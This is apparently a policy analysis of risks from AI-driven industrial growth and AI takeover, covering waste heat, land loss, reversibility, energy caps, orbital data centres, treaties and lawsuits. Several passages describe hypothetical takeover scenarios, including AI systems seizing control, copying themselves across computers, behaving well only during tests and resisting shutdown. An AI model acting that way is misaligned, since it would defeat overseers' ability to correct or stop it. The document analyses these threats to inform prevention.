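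Carbon dioxide emissions are still growing even though everyone knows about them, so harm doesn't have to be secret to continue. The argument that someone must hide the harm because observers would notice it assumes that noticing harm leads to stopping it.

The best defence of Vermeer's position is that people would be unlikely to ignore the changes for ten doublings. At one doubling a year, they would have a decade to react, and the early changes would be enormous. Extinction would also take more than 12 K of warming. Accidental extinction would therefore require people either to fail to respond for a very long time or to lose control earlier. This is a reasonable case against accidental extinction in a world that people still govern, but a much weaker one against displacement, because Vermeer's team set aside any catastrophe that left survivors, including one that killed most of humanity.

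In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, objects that the RAND team asked the wrong question. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI system that had gained control with so few deaths would have no reason to hurry and could cause extinction later by any method it chose.

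One of the group's readers replies that this changes the subject, because Vermeer's team was studying ways to kill everyone and the group offers no concrete method of its own. The group's point about the order of events still holds, because Vermeer treats concealment and human resistance as obstacles, and both would largely disappear once people had lost control. The comparison with the Netherlands may also be too optimistic about what would follow. Foreign armies freed the country five years later, but a worldwide takeover would leave nobody outside to do the same.

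### When environmental signs would help

The table shows how the order of events affects the value of environmental signs.

| Order of events | Example | Would environmental signs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage builds up while governments still control industry | An arms race with obedient machines | Yes, including temperature if growth is slow |
| People lose control while industry grows | Critch's production web | Only the earliest, such as power station orders and rising energy use |
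| A takeover comes before the boom | *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's estimates | No, because the damage starts too late |
| AI systems secretly prepare to heat the planet | Vermeer's scenario with industrial gases | Mines and chemical plants could give the plot away, but warming would come too late |

In the second case, a sign helps only if the response can finish before people lose control:

tS + R < tC

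Suppose that energy use doubles every year and that people lose the ability to intervene after five years. If they respond as quickly as governments did to the ozone hole, which took 28 months, they have to start within two years and eight months. They would finish with 20 months to spare if they started when energy use had doubled, but four months too late if they waited until it was eight times today's level, which would take three years. Thermometers wouldn't show 1 K of warming from waste heat until about seven and a half years had passed, two and a half years after people lost the ability to intervene.

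Slower growth would not necessarily make the signs more useful. Suppose energy use doubled every two years but people still lost control after five. The first doubling would leave three years, just enough time for the same response. Energy use would not reach eight times today's level until the sixth year, a year after people had lost control. Slow growth gives people more warning of environmental harm, but if they lose control for other reasons, they will have seen less damage by then.

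People would probably not know whether the damage was coming before or after they lost control. Shrinking farmland or rising waste heat would be a reason to act whatever the order, but the absence of such signs would be weak evidence of safety.

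## What could be stopped or undone in each case?

If people shut down an overgrown machine industry, most of the warming from its waste heat would disappear within about ten years. Much of its carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries, and extinct species would never return. A successful takeover might allow no recovery, because the AI systems would defend their position.

### Heat

Machines stop producing waste heat when somebody cuts the power, and the planet then cools in two stages. The air, land and top of the ocean cool within years, while the deep ocean takes centuries. Held, Winton and colleagues separated these stages in a detailed climate model in *Probing the Fast and Slow Components of Global Warming*. They ran the model to 2300 and, at four points, abruptly removed all the heating people had added since 1860. Most of the warming then shrank by nearly two-thirds in under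 five years, and kept shrinking at the same proportional rate. About 0.1 K remained after removal in 2000, 0.4 K in 2100 and 1.4 K in 2300, because the deep ocean had had longer to warm.

Removing greenhouse gases overnight is possible only in a thought experiment, but shutting down the industry would stop its waste heat that quickly.

The two-layer equations that describe the ocean's delay also describe the cooling. Once the added heating stops, the surface warming falls within years to

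γT0 / (λ + γ)

where T0 is the warming of the deep ocean. With Geoffroy and colleagues' average values, this is 39% of T0. If energy use had doubled every year, the deep ocean would hardly have warmed. Suppose that waste heat had warmed the surface by 12 K when people shut everything down. About 4 K would remain after five years and 1.3 K after ten, and the slow remainder would be only 0.2 K. If energy use had doubled every 35 years instead, the slow remainder would be about 1.3 K. Fast growth gives people less time to act, but the heat it adds is easier to get rid of.

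Cooling could take longer than this. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011) puts the response time of the ocean's upper layer alone at about a decade, and mixing with deeper water lengthens it by an amount that depends on how sensitive the climate is. Even on the faster estimate, the surface would stay more than 6 K too warm for about three years after the shutdown, which is long enough to ruin several harvests.

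Held and colleagues also left out ice sheets and changes in vegetation, which may not recover when the temperature does. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) estimated that the greenhouse gases then in the air would eventually add 0.6°C of warming as the ocean caught up and another 1.4°C as ice sheets melted and vegetation shifted. A few hot years would melt much less ice than centuries of warming, but cooler weather afterwards would not bring back a forest that had burned.

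### Carbon dioxide

Closing a coal plant stops its emissions but doesn't remove the carbon dioxide it has already emitted. The IPCC's 2013 report estimated that 15 to 40% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. It also found that temperatures would remain roughly constant for many centuries after emissions stopped, so the extra kelvin of warming from emitting 2.2 trillion tonnes would last that long too.

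People could remove the carbon dioxide from the air. Current capture machines need roughly 8 billion joules per tonne, so removing 2.2 trillion tonnes would take about 17,600 EJ, or 29 years of the world's current energy use. An economy that used eight times as much energy as today's could do it in about seven years with half its supply, if it had somewhere to store the gas. Industrial growth would therefore provide the means to reverse the warming it caused, but only if people still controlled the machines.

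### Land and species

Workers could remove solar panels from a field in months. How soon the land recovered would depend on what the builders had done to it. Lourens Poorter and colleagues reported in 2021 on 77 tropical sites where forest was growing back. After light use, the soil took less than ten years to return to 90% of its original condition. The number of species took 25 to 60 years to recover, and the original mix of species took more than 120. Land under factories would probably take much longer, especially if builders had stripped the topsoil. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, two or three centimetres of soil can take up to 1,000 years to form.

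Even a quick recovery could be too slow for people who had lost their food supply. World grain stocks equal about 30% of a year's consumption, or less than four months' worth. If farmers needed two years to bring the fields back, people would need another source of food in the meantime.

Extinction is the least reversible physical harm. Balbi and Lingam note that a couple of past mass extinctions coincided with temperature changes of around 10 K, and biodiversity generally took millions of years to recover from such events. A brief spike of waste heat could therefore do permanent damage.

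### Could people still switch the machines off?

People could survive without most of an overgrown industry. When waste heat had warmed the planet by 1 K, energy use would be 83 times today's, so people could switch off almost 99% of industry and still have as much energy as now. Choosing which 1% to keep would be difficult. If the same AI systems ran the steelworks, the water pumps and the hospitals, shutting down one might disable the others. Governments could prepare by keeping a separate system for food, water and power that people knew how to run. This would take a smaller share of the machine economy's output as that economy grew richer.

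Owners would also resist a shutdown, as would anyone whose pension depended on the factories. In Critch's production web, the companies can fight a shutdown. If states no longer needed their citizens as soldiers or taxpayers, as Binder fears, a majority that wanted the machines off might not be able to force a shutdown.

Haste could lock in bad decisions even while people remained in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a scenario in which a century of technological change happens in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. For decision-makers, it would be like living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A parliament might give machines the right to own land, then find the decision hard to reverse because the machines could pay for better lawyers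 than anyone challenging it.

A successful takeover would be harder to reverse than any of this. Human dictators age, and they need helpers who may desert them. An AI system could run as many copies on many computers and might not need human helpers. If it controlled only one country, others could still try to defeat it, but their chances would soon get worse. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A five-year head start would mean 32 times the production.

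### Limiting industry

A cap on total energy use would be the most direct protection against waste heat. Slower growth would only postpone reaching the limit, as Balbi and Lingam point out. A cap at eight times today's energy use would hold the warming from waste heat to about 0.3 K, even with feedbacks included.

The cap need not keep people poor. With efficient electric machines, eight times the energy could support about 16 times today's output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions, so 16 times may or may not be enough. To spare cropland, the power would have to be generated in deserts, at sea or in reactors.

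Taxes would be less reliable because automated labour could be very profitable. A robot that drew one kilowatt around the clock would use about $900 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If it replaced human labour costing $30 an hour, it would save about $263,000 a year. A tax that raised the price of electricity tenfold would take only 3% of that saving. The tax would affect aluminium smelters much more, and it would take a larger share of the earnings from robots as they became common and earned less. But a government that set the tax too low might not find out until industry had doubled again.

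Reinvestment would have to fall sharply to slow growth to today's pace. Binder's automated economy doubles every 20 months when it reinvests half its output. Growth is roughly proportional to the share reinvested, so the economy would have to reinvest less than 4% of its output to double every 23 years, as the world's electricity use does now. Making whatever people consumed instead would also take energy.

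Farmland is easier to protect than the climate because a country can start without waiting for others. A law against building on fields and habitat keeps food growing there for as long as courts enforce it, whereas a country that caps its own energy use still warms along with the rest of the world. Pollution limits fall in between because one government can make its factories filter their smoke, but long-lived chemicals that spread around the world need an international agreement like the Montreal Protocol. Regulators would also have to test new substances before factories released them.

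Engineers might also try to cool the planet while industry kept growing. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and sunshades in space. By their formula, cancelling 1 K of warming from waste heat would require blocking about 1.4% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Cancelling 12 K would require blocking 18%, which would also reduce the light crops need. If this shading failed while the machines kept running, most of the warming it had offset would appear within several years.

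### Moving industry into space

Orbital data centres have gone from proposal to early testing. In October 2026 Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar power, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* Beals (2026) announced in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* that the satellite returned the first AI response from one of these chips in orbit later that month. Google thinks clusters of these satellites could become practical around 2035 if launch costs, now $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, fall to about $200.

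On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed SpaceX to deploy up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. The company hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027, according to *Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026). It must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?* Missing any of these deadlines would void the licence. SpaceX needs further approval for satellites above 600 kilometres, because the FCC has not accepted its plan for debris there.

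A million satellites using an average of 175 kilowatts each would need 175 GW, about three times as much as all of today's data centres use but less than 1% of world energy use. If the satellites lasted five years, as Starlink's are expected to, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year. Even at 60 per rocket, that would take nine launches a day. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites at least 70 metres across, so fewer might fit.

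The astrophysicist Adam Becker calls the million-satellite goal "a fantasy", partly because heat can leave a satellite only as radiation. Cooling a single satellite looks solvable, since the first design has 160 square metres of radiators, which could shed 175 kilowatts at around 50°C if both faces radiated freely. The number of launches needed looks like the harder problem.

Moving computers into orbit wouldn't protect the Earth if the factories stayed, because data centres use only 0.3% of the world's energy, and power beamed down to the factories would still heat the planet. Industry in low orbit could also heat the Earth. At 500 kilometres, the planet fills nearly a third of a satellite's view, so up to a third of the heat from the satellite's radiators could reach it. Moving industry to that height would therefore allow fewer than two extra doublings before it caused the same warming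 as industry on the ground. A much higher orbit would avoid this.

Putting data centres on satellites could also make a takeover harder to stop. SpaceX favours orbit for them partly because there are no neighbours to object. Satellites also have their own solar panels, so a city couldn't cut off their electricity as it can for a data centre on the ground. People who controlled the rockets could stop sending replacements, but the existing satellites might keep working for years.

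### Preventing a takeover

Because a takeover may be irreversible, measures against it have to work beforehand. Developers can test a system for dangerous abilities and goals before they use it. They can also secure the computers it runs on, so that rivals cannot steal it and it cannot copy itself elsewhere. But a system that behaves well only during tests would pass them, and security fails if the system finds flaws faster than people fix them. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

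Governments could instead limit which systems companies develop or release. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* reports that the US executive branch already decides, without legislation, which companies may release their models and which customers may use them. Because no law requires these limits, officials can also drop them without Congress.

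Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so they are easier to regulate than the millions of firms that use energy. This advantage may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability was falling to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a system that only the largest companies can train today would need about an eightieth of the computing in four years.

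### Measures that would help with both

A limit on computing capacity would slow AI development and restrict how many AI workers could run factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing used for leading training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms added a factor of three, and improvements after training added about another three, for a combined gain of roughly 40-fold a year. If governments froze computing at its present level, the other two factors would still give a ninefold gain each year, so progress that now takes one year would take about 20 months.

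The delay could be longer, because researchers need computers to discover better algorithms. But a fixed limit would gradually lose its effect, so governments would have to keep lowering it or use the extra time to prepare something better.

They could also require human approval for every large power connection, mine and change of land use, and keep a manual way to disconnect each site. These controls apply to both cases, because AI systems would need power and materials to replace human workers after a takeover, and AI-driven industry could not displace people without land or energy. Human approval would protect people only if officials examined the applications instead of signing whatever the software recommended.

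| Measure | Protects against | When it has to start | Who must agree | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on energy use | Displacement | Within the first few doublings | All large economies | A major country that refuses |
| Protected farmland and habitat | Displacement | Before builders convert the land | Each country separately | High land prices, weak courts |
| Pollution limits | Displacement | Before long-lived chemicals spread | One country or many, depending on the chemical | Substances that nobody tests for |
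| Industry in space | Displacement | Before industry on the ground grows too large | Companies and the states that license them | Launch costs, power sent back to Earth |
| Testing and security | Takeover | Before a system can evade them | Developers, or governments that compel them | Systems that hide their goals, stolen models |
| Limits on the most capable systems | Takeover | Before people lose control | Every country with a leading developer | Secret projects, cheaper training |
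| Limit on computing | Both | While few companies can make advanced chips | Countries that make or buy the chips | More efficient algorithms |
| Human approval for power and land | Both | While people still run the grid | Each country separately | Officials who defer to AI |

### Would some country always say yes?

Binder argues that no ban on automated growth would last. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move next door. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder concludes that at least one country would allow it, because doing so would make that country much richer within a few years.

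Verified international limits could work without every country's agreement if members could detect and restrain the countries that didn't join. A small holdout that started with 1% of the world's industry and doubled it every year while everyone else stood still would need six or seven years to match the rest combined, plus the time taken by the slow start. Satellites would show its power stations long before then. It would also need advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. Other countries could refuse to sell it chips or to buy its goods.

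Nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and inspectors check their nuclear sites. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested bombs since then. One determined holdout could matter more with automated industry, because its advantage would keep doubling.

Binder's argument is strongest for the great powers. A country with 30% of the world's industry, roughly China's share of manufacturing, could overtake the rest of the world in little more than a year if its industry doubled every year. No group of smaller countries could contain it for long, so the limits would have to suit both the United States and China. A generous cap would help, since both could become much richer under it. Each would still want to know that the other wasn't building an automated army, and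 the cap would have to cover military factories too.

Leaders might also refuse to build AI-driven industry out of self-interest. Binder's holdout expects to keep the wealth, but a ruler who thought the machines might seize power would have less reason to build them. Convincing evidence of takeover risk could therefore help prevent displacement too.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should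 benefit the public.

Burnham hopes leaders will agree to the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has put this agreement ahead of its own AI law.

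The compact is only a proposal for now. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico investigation, says few people know what form it will take. The compact needs American and Chinese support, and Britain will probably begin with private talks instead of pressing for a major step in Miami. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

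Some developers are more sympathetic. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit in Manchester. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold between the proposal and the summit.

The compact is meant to prevent loss of control over AI systems. Independent checks could be the start of a verification system. But the four guardrails set no limit on computing or capability and don't address energy or land, so a country could follow all of them and still cover its fields with solar panels.

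### The lawsuit against the developers

On 12 November four American non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want an immediate order against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best, Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. The complaint relies on a Californian law against unfair competition. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as their computer systems, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

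Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the freeze is a request, and that nothing has changed for the companies' users. If the judge granted it, the freeze could take effect much sooner than a treaty. It would cover several of the world's leading developers, but not their Chinese competitors. Today's models would stay in use, and companies could keep building data centres and robots to run them.

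Other cases ask for narrower orders. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, so the only pause was voluntary and OpenAI could end it on its own.
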